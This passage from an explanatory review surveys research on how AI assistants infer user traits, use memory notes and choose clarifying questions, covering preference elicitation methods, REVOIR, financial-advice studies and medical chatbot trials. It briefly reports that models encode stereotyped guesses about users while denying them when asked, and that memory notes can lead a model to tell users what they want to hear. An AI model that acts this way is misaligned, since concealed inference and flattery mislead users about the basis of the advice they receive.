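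Users can't uncover such assumptions by asking about them. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated conversations in which a user asked three small open models for tips about food, drinks, hobbies or teasing from friends. Some topics were neutral and others were stereotypes of a group. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect what the models' internal activity encoded about the user. After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classed the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma 2, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. Yet when the user asked directly about their own race or another such trait, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time.

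Even when users stated their gender at the start, if they then talked about hobbies associated with another gender, the probe showed Llama 3.1 registering the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are far smaller than today's leading systems, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. *DAIQ* (2025), which tested whether models guess a user's demographics from a single question, concludes that declining to guess is the only reliable protection.

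### Memory and linked accounts

Assistants with memory keep short notes about the user, such as "works as a nurse" or "is saving for a house". *PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models handle such notes, explains that some assistants extract them after every message and others at the end of a session. Many then insert the whole list before each new question. A note can supply a parameter the user left out, so the assistant doesn't have to ask for it.

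A personal detail can also influence an answer it has nothing to do with, which *PersistBench* calls cross-domain leakage, or lead the model to tell users what they want to hear. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) cites recent findings that distracting or intrusive personal details can make an answer worse.

Notes also go out of date. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) points out that tests of memory have usually checked whether a model can retrieve a stored fact, as if facts about people stayed true forever. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested what happens when they don't. In each of their 400 scenarios, a later remark makes an earlier one obsolete without contradicting it. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions breaking a leg. The researchers buried the two remarks in a long history of unrelated chat and then asked three kinds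 of question:

- whether the old fact still holds
- a request that takes the old fact for granted, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day
- an ordinary request that depends on the new fact, such as a commuting plan for the week

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing models, with 55% correct overall. It got 81% of the direct questions right and 63% of the ordinary requests, but only 22% of the requests that took the old fact for granted. The ordinary requests are the most realistic for advice, because people with a broken leg don't usually ask about bike maintenance. GPT-5.4 got 23% of the ordinary requests right and 16% overall.

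Newer models may well do better, and some of the scenarios are debatable. One treats dry heat and a scorpion in the user's boot as proof that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a sensible assistant might ask where they live now.

LightMem, a memory system running on the older GPT-4o mini, found the newer remark for 68% of the ordinary requests but failed to use it in 79% of those cases. Chao and colleagues had more success with a prototype that reviews old notes whenever something new comes in and marks each as current, outdated, replaced or unknown. The prototype raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 9% to 68%, although it got only 38% of the ordinary requests right. The "unknown" mark looks especially useful for advice, since it could prompt the assistant to ask the user.

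An outdated note is worse than a missing one because it makes the assistant overconfident. In the savings example from the previous section, a question about timing is worth 24 points if the user has a 30% chance of needing the money soon. A note describing the user as a long-term investor might lower the assistant's estimate to 2%, so the question seems worth less than 2 points and the assistant doesn't ask it. But if three in ten users with such a note have since changed their plans, the question is still worth 24 points.

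Linking a bank account avoids part of this problem because the balance updates automatically. But the assistant gets data only from the accounts the user has linked, and that data doesn't show what the money is for. A balance of $20,000 looks the same whether it is a house deposit due in March or an inheritance the owner won't touch for decades.

### When the assistant has the facts but doesn't use them

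Choukhmane and colleagues tested whether it helps for users to tell the assistant more. In their most structured prompt, which they call the academic prompt, they supplied the personal details and the forecasts and told GPT-5.2 to act as an adviser with academic training in lifetime financial planning.

The advice improved with the academic prompt. The implied discount factor fell from 1.034 to 0.990, and round numbers became less common. People who lost their jobs also cut their spending by less and recovered sooner. With the respondents' own prompts, they had cut it by about half, in line with their income, even when they had plenty of savings.

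But the extra personal facts can't explain most of this improvement. In another test, the researchers added all of the same details to the respondents' own prompts and again asked for dollar amounts directly. The share of saving rates at multiples of 10% fell from 31% to 19%, but 92% of retirement withdrawals were still at or below 4%, and the cut in spending after a job loss hardly changed.

Something else in the academic prompt must have made the difference, possibly the instruction to plan over a lifetime. The prompt also said that the client was single, had no dependents and didn't care about wealth after death. That last preference is a value judgement and a good reason to spend more in retirement. All these details changed together, so nobody can say how much each one contributed.

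GPT-5.2 kept one habit even with the academic prompt. It mostly gave advice about where to put new savings and let the existing mix of investments drift with the market, although it had each person's exact holdings. When stocks rise faster than other investments, they become a larger share of a portfolio, and an adviser would normally suggest selling some to restore the intended balance.

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) measured directly which facts affect the advice. They invented 1,000 clients, each with a full profile including age, income, savings, debt, dependents, investment timeline and risk tolerance. They spread the values widely and kept the main numerical ones almost uncorrelated to make the effect of each easier to isolate. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 then built a portfolio for every client from the same 20 products.

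To find out what drove the choices, Ross and Lo fitted a surrogate model, which is a simple statistical model that predicts the chatbot's portfolio from the client's profile. The surrogate gives each characteristic a share of the predictive weight, and the shares add up to 1. Their measure of concentration is the sum of the squared shares:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

The concentration would be 0.10 if ten characteristics mattered equally and 1 if only one mattered. It was 0.78 for the share that GPT-4o put in stocks, and the surrogate reproduced 88% of the variation in that share between clients. A client's stated risk tolerance was nearly enough to predict the share.

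Ross and Lo report that risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight across most models, but their detailed results are more varied. For stocks, its weight was 88% in GPT-4o, 69% in GPT-5.4 Nano, 55% in the full GPT-5.4 and 54% in GPT-5.4 Mini. For the amount GPT-5.4 kept in cash, the client's liquid assets mattered most, at 30%, which seems reasonable. The newer models appear to use more of the profile.

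Giving risk tolerance a heavy weight isn't a mistake in itself. Merton's formula, which the first section introduced, includes risk aversion but not age or income. Ross and Lo reply that their argument doesn't depend on any particular portfolio being correct. Financial rules require advisers to consider *risk capacity*, how much loss a person's finances can bear, as well as the client's willingness to take risks. Someone who ticks "aggressive" but needs the money within five years may have the willingness without the capacity. Answers about risk tolerance are also often unreliable, which makes it risky to rely so heavily on one.

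Using more of the profile didn't make the portfolios more individual, either. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between two clients' portfolios was 0.36 for GPT-5.4 and 0.26 for GPT-4o. When Ross and Lo required the models to search the web for current market conditions first, GPT-5.4's portfolios became slightly more diversified, but their average similarity rose to 0.43.

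An assistant may therefore ignore a parameter even when the user supplies it, which also affects the value of asking. The calculations in the previous section assumed that the assistant would switch from stocks to savings once it learned that the user needs the money soon. If it recommends the same fund whatever the user says, asking about timing leaves the user worse off, because they have spent time answering and now have reason to believe that the advice takes their deadline into account.

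## Methods for choosing questions

The ratings in the savings example were given, but few people could say how many points out of 100 a savings account is worth to them. *Preference elicitation* means finding out what someone wants by asking them questions or offering them choices. The older methods come from economics, medicine and market research and supply most of the ideas behind newer systems in which a language model picks the questions.

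### The standard gamble

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, set out the standard gamble in 1947. It measures how much a person values an outcome by the risk they would run to get something better:

1. The questioner picks the best and worst outcomes that could happen and scores them 1 and 0.
2. The person chooses between the outcome being measured, for certain, and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst one otherwise.
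3. The questioner changes *p* and asks again until the person's choice flips.
4. The value of *p* at which the person has no preference becomes the outcome's score.

In the savings example, a savings account was rated 60 out of 100 for someone who doesn't need the money soon. Under the standard gamble, this rating means the person would be equally happy with the savings account or a gamble with a 60% chance of the best result in the table (years of growth in stocks) and a 40% chance of the worst (selling just after a crash to pay a bill).

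*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a way to measure how a patient values a health condition. The patient imagines having the condition and being offered a pill that cures it with probability *p* and otherwise causes a painless death. The questioner usually lowers *p* in small steps until the patient refuses the pill. The final score depends partly on the order in which the questioner tries the values. People also make the most mistakes near the point where their choice changes, which is the point the procedure has to find.

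Length is another problem, since each outcome needs its own series of questions. In the prenatal testing decision that Chajewska and colleagues studied, combinations of test, result, miscarriage and later pregnancy produced more than 70 possible outcomes. Few patients would complete an interview that long, and even fewer people would do so in a chat window.

### Paired comparisons and conjoint analysis

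People find it easier to choose between two options than to give each one a numerical value. Conjoint analysis, which companies use to design and market products, is based on such choices. A person makes a series of choices between options with different features, and the analyst works out from them how much weight the person gives to each feature. For example, one savings account might pay 4% with instant access, while another pays 5% but locks the money up for two years. Someone who picks the first prefers instant access to the extra percentage point of interest.

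The usual way to turn choices into weights is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(person chooses A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An option's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the weight the person gives it. If two options have equal scores, the person picks either one half the time. They pick the higher-scoring option 73% of the time if it leads by one point, and 88% of the time if it leads by two. Because the model allows for careless choices, one odd answer doesn't overturn the estimate.

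The analyst uses Bayes' rule to update the estimate of a person's preferences after each choice. Suppose the analyst thinks two kinds of saver are equally likely: one who values instant access and would pick the 4% account 88% of the time, and one who would pick each account half the time. If the person picks the 4% account, the chance that they are the first kind rises from 50% to 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 0.50), or about 64%. An adaptive conjoint survey can stop once the estimated weights are precise enough, whereas a conventional one stops after a fixed number of choices.

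Inferring weights seems to be worth the extra work. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) asked people to rank ten features of news articles by importance, and also inferred weights from their choices between pairs of features. The inferred weights were better than the rankings at predicting which articles people would choose. A ranking leaves out how much more the top feature matters than the second, and people find that hard to state.

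### Bayesian elicitation

Chajewska and colleagues cut the interview short by starting from what other people want. They had the preferences of 51 pregnant women, which an earlier study had measured, and used them to estimate how preferences vary among patients. For a new patient, their program repeats four steps:

1. It finds the best course of action on average, across all the preferences the patient might have.
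2. It estimates the expected loss from stopping now, meaning how much better off the patient would be, on average, with advice based on her true preferences.
3. If that loss is below a set threshold, it stops and makes its recommendation.
4. Otherwise it asks the standard-gamble question with the highest value of information, rules out all preferences that contradict the answer, and starts again.

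The program asks whether an outcome's score is above or below a particular value, then often moves on to a different outcome. It never searches for the exact point at which the patient's choice changes.

In the savings example, the expected loss from recommending stocks without asking is 24 points, which equals the value of a perfect answer about timing. With a threshold of 5 points, the assistant would keep asking until the chance that the user needs the money soon fell below one in sixteen, or until it switched to recommending savings with a similarly low expected loss.

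To test the program, Chajewska and colleagues estimated the spread of preferences from four-fifths of the women and used the recorded preferences of the rest to answer its questions. The program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with the looser of two thresholds, depending on the mother's age, and 5.9 to 9.0 with the stricter one. The questions were fairly easy to answer, because the values it asked about were usually far from the point where the woman's choice would change.

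With the looser threshold, the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst outcomes. The largest loss was 0.28. A threshold on the *expected* loss does not guarantee a small loss for a patient with unusual preferences, and 51 women is a small sample for learning which preferences are unusual.

The program also treats every answer as correct. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, allowed for mistakes, so that an answer makes some preferences less likely without ruling them out. Each question also has a cost, and questioning stops when the best available decision is worth more than asking anything further. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model for making a series of decisions when some of the facts are hidden.)

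Boutilier objected to the earlier method mainly because it looks only one question ahead. In a constructed example, six outcomes form a ring. The user likes two neighboring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, worth about 0.05 each, but the program isn't told which pair the user likes. Six of the possible decisions each lead to one of two neighboring outcomes with equal probability. A seventh always gives a result worth about 0.75.

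If the program asks nothing, the safe decision is clearly best, with a value of 0.75. A single question can at most narrow the possibilities to two pairs, and the best gamble is then worth only 0.725 on average. Every question therefore has a value of zero on its own, and a program that looks one step ahead asks nothing. But two or three questions are enough to identify the pair and get the user 0.95. Subtracting Boutilier's 0.02 per question still leaves at least 0.89.

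In personal advice, two facts can matter only in combination. An annuity might suit a retiree only if they are in good health and have nobody they want to leave money to. If neither fact alone would justify recommending one, an assistant that looks only one question ahead will ask about neither.

Planning a series of questions takes far more computation. For a problem with only four outcomes, Boutilier's program needed over three hours of preparation on a PC of the time, after which it could choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. It relied on rough approximations and frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

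### Minimax regret

Bayesian methods need probabilities, and it isn't obvious where an assistant would get a figure like the 0.3 in the savings example. Minimax regret does without them. The regret of a piece of advice is how much worse it turns out for the user than the best alternative would have. The rule is to find the largest regret that each option could cause and choose the option for which it is smallest:

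minimax regret = min over *x* of [ max over *u* and *x′* of ( *u*(*x′*) − *u*(*x*) ) ]

Here *x* is the option the assistant recommends, *x′* is any alternative, and *u* is any set of ratings the user might have, given what the assistant knows. The savings example has two possible sets of ratings, one for each answer about timing.

| | Regret if the user doesn't need the money soon | Regret if they need it soon | Largest regret |
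|---|---|---|---|
| Stock fund | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Savings account | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Minimax regret picks the savings account, whereas expected value picks the stock fund. If the user can split the money, and the rating of a split is the weighted average of the two options' ratings, minimax regret puts a third of the money in stocks. The largest regret is then about 27.

*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) turned the rule into a method for choosing questions. Its program starts with upper and lower limits on each of the user's ratings. It asks a question, tightens the limits to fit the answer, and recalculates the minimax regret. It stops when the regret falls to a set tolerance, which can be zero. Most questions ask whether a rating is above the midpoint of its current range, and the program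 can phrase these as standard gambles. It could also ask the user to compare its current recommendation with the strongest alternative.

Critics usually say the rule is too cautious. It would recommend the savings account even if only one user in a hundred needed the money soon, so 99 people would each lose 40 points to spare one person a loss of 80. Boutilier and colleagues reply that questions soon reduce the regret, so the caution has little effect on the final advice. This is true in the savings example, where one accurate answer about timing reduces the regret from 40 to zero.

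Options that nobody chooses can also affect the result. Suppose the saver hears about a speculative fund that would rate 150 for a long-term saver and −20 for someone who needs the money soon. The savings account's largest regret rises to 90, the stock fund's stays at 80, and the speculative fund's is 100. The rule now picks the stock fund instead of the savings account, although neither has changed.

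Boutilier and colleagues support the rule by pointing out that limits on ratings are often much easier to obtain than probabilities. They also report that clients who used such software for purchasing weren't satisfied with results that were good on average and wanted a guarantee about how much money they might be losing compared with the best choice.

An assistant with millions of users could find out roughly how many savers need their money soon, and ignoring that information would be odd. Minimax regret seems more useful when the probability is doubtful, for example because it relies on an outdated memory note, or when the user can't undo the decision.

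### Reducing uncertainty and improving the decision

Many systems choose the question that they expect to reduce their uncertainty the most. They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The expected information gain of a question is

current entropy − average entropy after the answer

This is convenient because the system doesn't need to know what decision the user faces. But it can lead to the wrong question. Suppose an assistant knows that a saver won't touch the money for at least ten years, and that a stock fund is the best choice for any horizon that long unless the saver has credit card debt. It can ask one of two questions:

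- **Will you need the money in 10, 15, 20 or 30 years?** If all four are equally likely, the answer provides 2 bits of information. The advice is the same in every case, so the question is worth nothing.
- **Do you have any credit card debt?** If one saver in ten does, the answer provides only about 0.47 bits. But if paying off the card is 50 points better than the stock fund for those savers, the question is worth 5 points.

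An assistant that maximizes information gain asks about the horizon. This is a mistake, but the user would probably find the question sensible, so the mistake is harder to spot than an obviously irrelevant question.

Boutilier and colleagues saw the difference in their experiments. One of their strategies always asked about the rating with the widest range. Another asked only about ratings that affected the current recommendation or its strongest rival. They tried both on a car rental problem with 150 ratings, using simulated users who always answered correctly. The second strategy reduced the minimax regret from about 18% of the value of the best choice to under 2% in 80 questions. The first did much worse, partly because it asked about combinations of features that no available car had. (Eighty questions is still far too many for a chat, but most requests for advice involve far fewer than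 150 ratings.)

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information. The two are equal when there is no penalty for asking questions and the system's only goal is to identify what the user wants, scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. That goal is reasonable for a survey, but people who want advice usually care about the decision.

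### Language models as interviewers

The classical methods require someone to list the outcomes or features in advance. Language models removed much of that work. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) told GPT-4 to interview people for five minutes about one of three topics: which online articles they liked, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address. GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or wrote examples for them to judge. It then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

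The study had 388 participants across all its versions. GPT-4's predictions improved more after an interview with yes-or-no questions than after people wrote a paragraph about their preferences. This held for all three topics, although the study was too small to settle the result for the moral one. Written descriptions could also be misleading. For example, one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" but later accepted one ending in ".edu".

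The researchers told GPT-4 to ask informative questions but gave it no formula for choosing them, and the interview ended when time ran out. Handa and colleagues combined a language model with Bayesian elicitation to make the choice more systematic. GPT-4 listed and ranked ten features that might matter to a reader of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science. A separate statistical model chose the comparison with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 put it into words. After each answer, the statistical model updated the feature weights.

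With about 40 people testing each version, this method did better than letting GPT-4 choose its own comparisons. The statistical model also made better predictions than GPT-4 from the same answers. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons of either kind, since people can mention things in a free answer that aren't on a preset list of features. The statistical model couldn't use free answers, so the study didn't test it with open-ended questions, which looks like the best combination.

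One participant complained that GPT-4 ignored much of what they said, "as though it had its own 'agenda'." *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) examines this problem in newer models by simulating how a model's own preferences about what to learn affect a series of questions. The simulations don't include real conversations, and they rely on the model's own assessment of which information is worth having. For advice, it is better to assess information by its relevance to the decision the user has to make.

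*VISTA* (2026), which infers a person's values from a few survey answers, is a partial solution. After each answer, it draws 64 samples from its current estimate of the person's values and uses them to choose the next question. It picks the question expected to reveal most about the specific answers it must predict, rather than the one that best reduces its overall uncertainty about the person. If those answers determine the advice, this should avoid most questions like the one about 10 or 30 years. *VISTA* can also stop at a different point for each user, depending on how much their answers have revealed.

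### REVOIR: comparing a question with an answer

The system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues is called REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. It uses a language model to carry out the calculation that Chajewska and colleagues did with a table of ratings, so nobody has to list the outcomes in advance. In its tests on ambiguous factual questions, it worked as follows:

1. **Candidate intents.** The language model writes five descriptions of what the user might want. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the system converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.
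2. **The value of acting.** The model drafts an answer and rates how well it would serve each candidate intent. The weighted average, minus the user's effort in reading the answer, is the value of acting now.
3. **The value of asking.** The model writes five possible questions. For each one, it simulates the reply of a user with each candidate intent, revises the weights, drafts a new answer and rates that. The value of asking is the weighted average for the best question, minus the effort of reading and replying.
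4. **The decision.** The system does whichever is worth more.

The effort penalty for a message depends on its word budget. It is zero within the budget and rises with length beyond that. At twice the budget, it equals the value of a perfect answer.

If the user can correct a wrong answer, step 2 also includes the benefit of a correction. To estimate this benefit, the model simulates what each kind of user would say and how good the next answer would be. REVOIR then multiplies the benefit by the chance of a correction, which it assumes is 1 minus the largest weight. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for example, give a 30% chance.

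This shortcut probably makes REVOIR rely too much on corrections. With the ratings from the savings example and 5 points of effort per message from the user, it gives recommending stocks a value of 70 + 0.3 × (94 − 5) = 96.7. That can't be right, since even an assistant that knew the user's timing would average only 94. The formula uses the average result for all users as the value of a correction, but only people who need their money soon have anything to correct. If 80% of them speak up, as in the earlier calculation, recommending stocks without asking is worth 88 and asking first is worth 89.

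### How well REVOIR works

ADAPT tests an assistant that prepares meals in a simulated home for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The assistant's score is the share of those preferences it satisfies. All the systems tested used the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024.

REVOIR satisfied 56% of preferences for new users and 59% for users whose profiles it had seen as examples. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned for this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Without any example profiles, it roughly matched that assistant while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

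REVOIR also keeps an explicit record of what the user might want and uses it to plan the meal. Its results improved substantially when it tracked each preference separately, which suggests that this record accounts for a good part of the gain. Better questions alone can't explain the gain, because an assistant that always asks should learn at least as much about the user. REVOIR still missed more than 40% of preferences.

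The test on ambiguous factual questions compares information gain with the value of information more cleanly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of REVOIR that differed only in maximizing information gain. With Llama 3.1 8B and no corrections allowed, REVOIR's best correctness score was 0.553 out of 1, with an average of 5.6 questions. The information-gain version asked up to 9 questions and never scored above 0.540. The difference in correctness is slight, but the information-gain version kept asking after its answers had stopped improving. With the newer GPT-5.4 mini, that version and a system that asked until its confidence was high enough gave answers of similar quality to REVOIR's, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

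For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.495 when it answered without asking anything, and 0.619 when it was given the correct answer and only had to rephrase it. REVOIR closed nearly half of that gap. An ordinary agent scored slightly higher, at 0.564, by generating 20 replies at every turn and taking a vote on whether to ask, but that took considerably more computation.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether an ordinary agent makes better decisions about asking questions when it reasons for longer. They ran GPT-5.4 mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The model apparently used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to its first interpretation of the request. The tests used small, inexpensive models, so the strongest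 current ones may behave differently. Still, a user who turns up the reasoning effort for an important decision may well get a longer answer based on the same unstated assumptions.

### Simulated users and one-step lookahead

No published test has yet had real people use REVOIR. For the factual questions, GPT-4o mini played the user, with instructions that stated exactly what the user wanted to know. Human reviewers agreed with its decisions to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. REVOIR performed reasonably well even when the simulated user was inattentive. But people who want advice often haven't decided what they want, and a simulation that starts from a fixed intent can't test this situation.

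REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it has the weakness that Boutilier identified in 2002. It would not ask the retiree about health or heirs if only the two answers together would change the advice. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this and call for efficient ways to estimate the value of several questions together.

For personal advice, the list of candidate intents may be an even bigger weakness. REVOIR assigns value to a question only if the possible answers matter for at least one candidate intent. If the model writes five versions of what a saver might want and none involves credit card debt, REVOIR will assign no value to a question about debt, however common such debt is.

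## What questions gain and what they cost users

Unlike REVOIR's simulated users, real people forget things, misread questions, get bored and sometimes prefer not to answer. Health advice shows how much this matters, because patients often can't tell which symptoms are important and doctors can agree on a right answer to score against.

### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Each scenario described a patient's symptoms, habits and medical history, along with some irrelevant details. Participants imagined being the patient. They chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance,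 and named the conditions they had in mind. Four other doctors listed the conditions that counted as relevant.

Researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Members of the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models nearly always named a relevant condition. People using the same models usually didn't.

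| Stage | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the whole scenario | 91–99% |
| Model talks with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant gives a final answer | under 35% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. The models alone chose the right action 56% of the time on average. People using them did so less than 45% of the time, about the same as the control group.

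Clarifying questions could help mainly with the drop between the first two rows, which averages about 26 percentage points. The drop between the last two rows is larger, at 34 points or more, and occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct, so participants had to choose among them and did only slightly better than chance.

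Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked and sometimes unprompted. Participants had every relevant fact on screen. Someone who is actually ill has no written description to copy from, although they may remember their own symptoms better than a stranger's.

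More information didn't always help, either. In two conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. Two other participants sent very similar messages describing a brain bleed, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The experiment took place in autumn 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the percentages are out of date. People probably still find it about as hard to know what to mention.

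### A system that takes a medical history

Doctors deal with this difficulty by interviewing the patient. Microsoft's MAI-DxO imitates a panel of doctors who decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe how a single language model plays five roles:

- one ranks the three likeliest diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding
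- one picks up to three tests that best distinguish between them
- one argues against the leading diagnosis
- one looks for cheaper ways to learn the same thing
- one checks the panel's work for errors

This resembles the value-of-information reasoning in earlier sections. Eric Horvitz, who wrote the 1999 paper on LookOut, is a co-author.

The researchers tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It received only a short summary of each case and had to request everything else from a "gatekeeper", a second language model with the full case file. The gatekeeper provided a fact only when the system specifically requested it.

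*Science* published the study in October 2026 with updated results. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. The doctors worked alone, but in a hospital they could have consulted a specialist.

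字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) recounts a case from the paper that shows why patients need to be asked. The patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 on its own ordered a series of tests for nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, which hardly anyone who keeps falling would think to mention. A vitamin C test confirmed scurvy.

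A question can also replace expensive tests. In another case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, and the total cost was $795.

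In the 2025 version of the study, putting o3 in the panel raised its accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9% and cut the average cost from $7,850 to $4,735. Choosing questions and tests carefully mostly saved money for a strong model, while weaker models gained more accuracy.

The benchmark is a poor guide to how much an assistant should ask, because it charges $300 per visit regardless of how many questions the visit includes. In a published transcript, MAI-DxO asked 15 questions, in three batches of five, before ordering its first test. One question covered eight kinds of symptom. Another asked for every medicine, vitamin and supplement the patient took, with doses and start dates. The gatekeeper promptly listed six, but a tired person on a phone would probably struggle to remember more than three.

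冯 (2026), in *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者*, reports that another medical AI system, MIRA, averaged 87.8% diagnostic accuracy on more than 500 emergency cases, compared with 78.1% for a panel of six doctors. MIRA also took its histories from a simulated patient, whose replies matched the medical record.

### What the missing details are worth

Some researchers add the missing details to a request themselves, rather than having the assistant ask for them, and measure how much the answer improves. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, collected 653 questions that people had posted with photos on Korean websites, such as "How do I remove this?" A language model rewrote each question to spell out what the person had left implicit, and three people checked the rewrites. With the rewritten questions, GPT-5's score rose from 48% to 58%, and the score of GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller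 model, rose from 21% to 43%. Web search raised GPT-5's score on the original questions by less than the rewriting did.

These gains may overstate what a clarifying question could achieve. Much of the added detail came from the photo, so the rewrite partly supplied information the model could have taken from the image. Only 21 of the questions were about health.

For sensitive advice, the missing details are more often about the user's life. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (2025) introduced PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios in seven sensitive areas, each with and without the user's background. Adding the background raised safety scores by 43% across six models. The paper also describes an agent that chooses which details to request, which improved scores by up to 32% with an average of 2.7 questions. As in the study by Kempermann and colleagues, the details came from written profiles,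 so no real user had to agree to share them.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) grades whether models ask for missing context, one of its seven themes. It has 5,000 health conversations, with grading criteria written by 262 doctors. The models OpenAI tested at launch did worse on seeking context than on referring emergencies.

Asking helps only if the assistant identifies the right question, which REVOIR also struggled to do. Kaur, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The PROPER Approach to Proactivity*, trained a model to list considerations that users hadn't mentioned and might not know about. A second program selects a few that are relevant and don't overlap. The assistant then revises its first answer to cover them and may ask at most one question.

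With Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average score from 2.2 to 3.9 out of 5 for medical requests and from 1.3 to 2.1 for programming problems. A programming problem usually states its requirements, so there is less to uncover. GPT-5 assigned the scores under instructions that rewarded well-judged initiative. Real users might be less impressed by an assistant that brings up things they didn't ask about.

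### Simulated patients and real ones

Nearly all the gains so far were measured with simulated users. Bean and colleagues tested how well such users stand in for people by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. The simulated participants named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real ones. They also behaved much more uniformly. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated participants chose the right action or none did.

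The simulation didn't reliably predict where real people would struggle, either. Its scores for choosing an action were only weakly related to the human scores, and its scores for naming conditions weren't related to them. A developer who used simulated patients to find the scenarios that needed more questions would have picked scenarios more or less at random.

For *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Google researchers built an assistant that asked up to three clarifying questions per turn while also giving its best answer so far. In a randomized study, 130 adults brought their own health questions to this assistant and to an ordinary one, without knowing which was which. They rated the one that asked questions as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. In earlier interviews, participants had said they valued such questions even when it took several turns to get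 an answer.

That is encouraging, but people's ratings don't show whether the advice was right. Bean and colleagues measured correctness but didn't vary how much the models asked. The missing experiment would randomly assign real people to an assistant that asks questions or one that doesn't, then check whether their decisions were right. Microsoft has announced a step in this direction, a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors'.

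### Time, effort and careless answers

Survey researchers began measuring the burden of answering questions long before AI researchers did. Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality in a Web Survey*, told people that a survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes and varied the order of its 42 blocks of questions. The longer the stated time, the fewer people started or finished. When the same questions appeared later in the survey, people answered them faster, wrote less for open questions, and gave more uniform answers to sets of rating scales.

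Jon Krosnick's *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991) explains why people sometimes answer survey questions carelessly. Answering properly takes four steps: understanding the question, searching memory, forming a judgement, and fitting that judgement to the available answers. People who want to save effort do the middle steps badly or skip them, which Krosnick calls *satisficing*. They might pick the first acceptable option, agree with whatever the question proposes, give every item the same rating, or say they don't know. People are more likely to satisfice when questions are harder and when they have less ability or motivation to answer.

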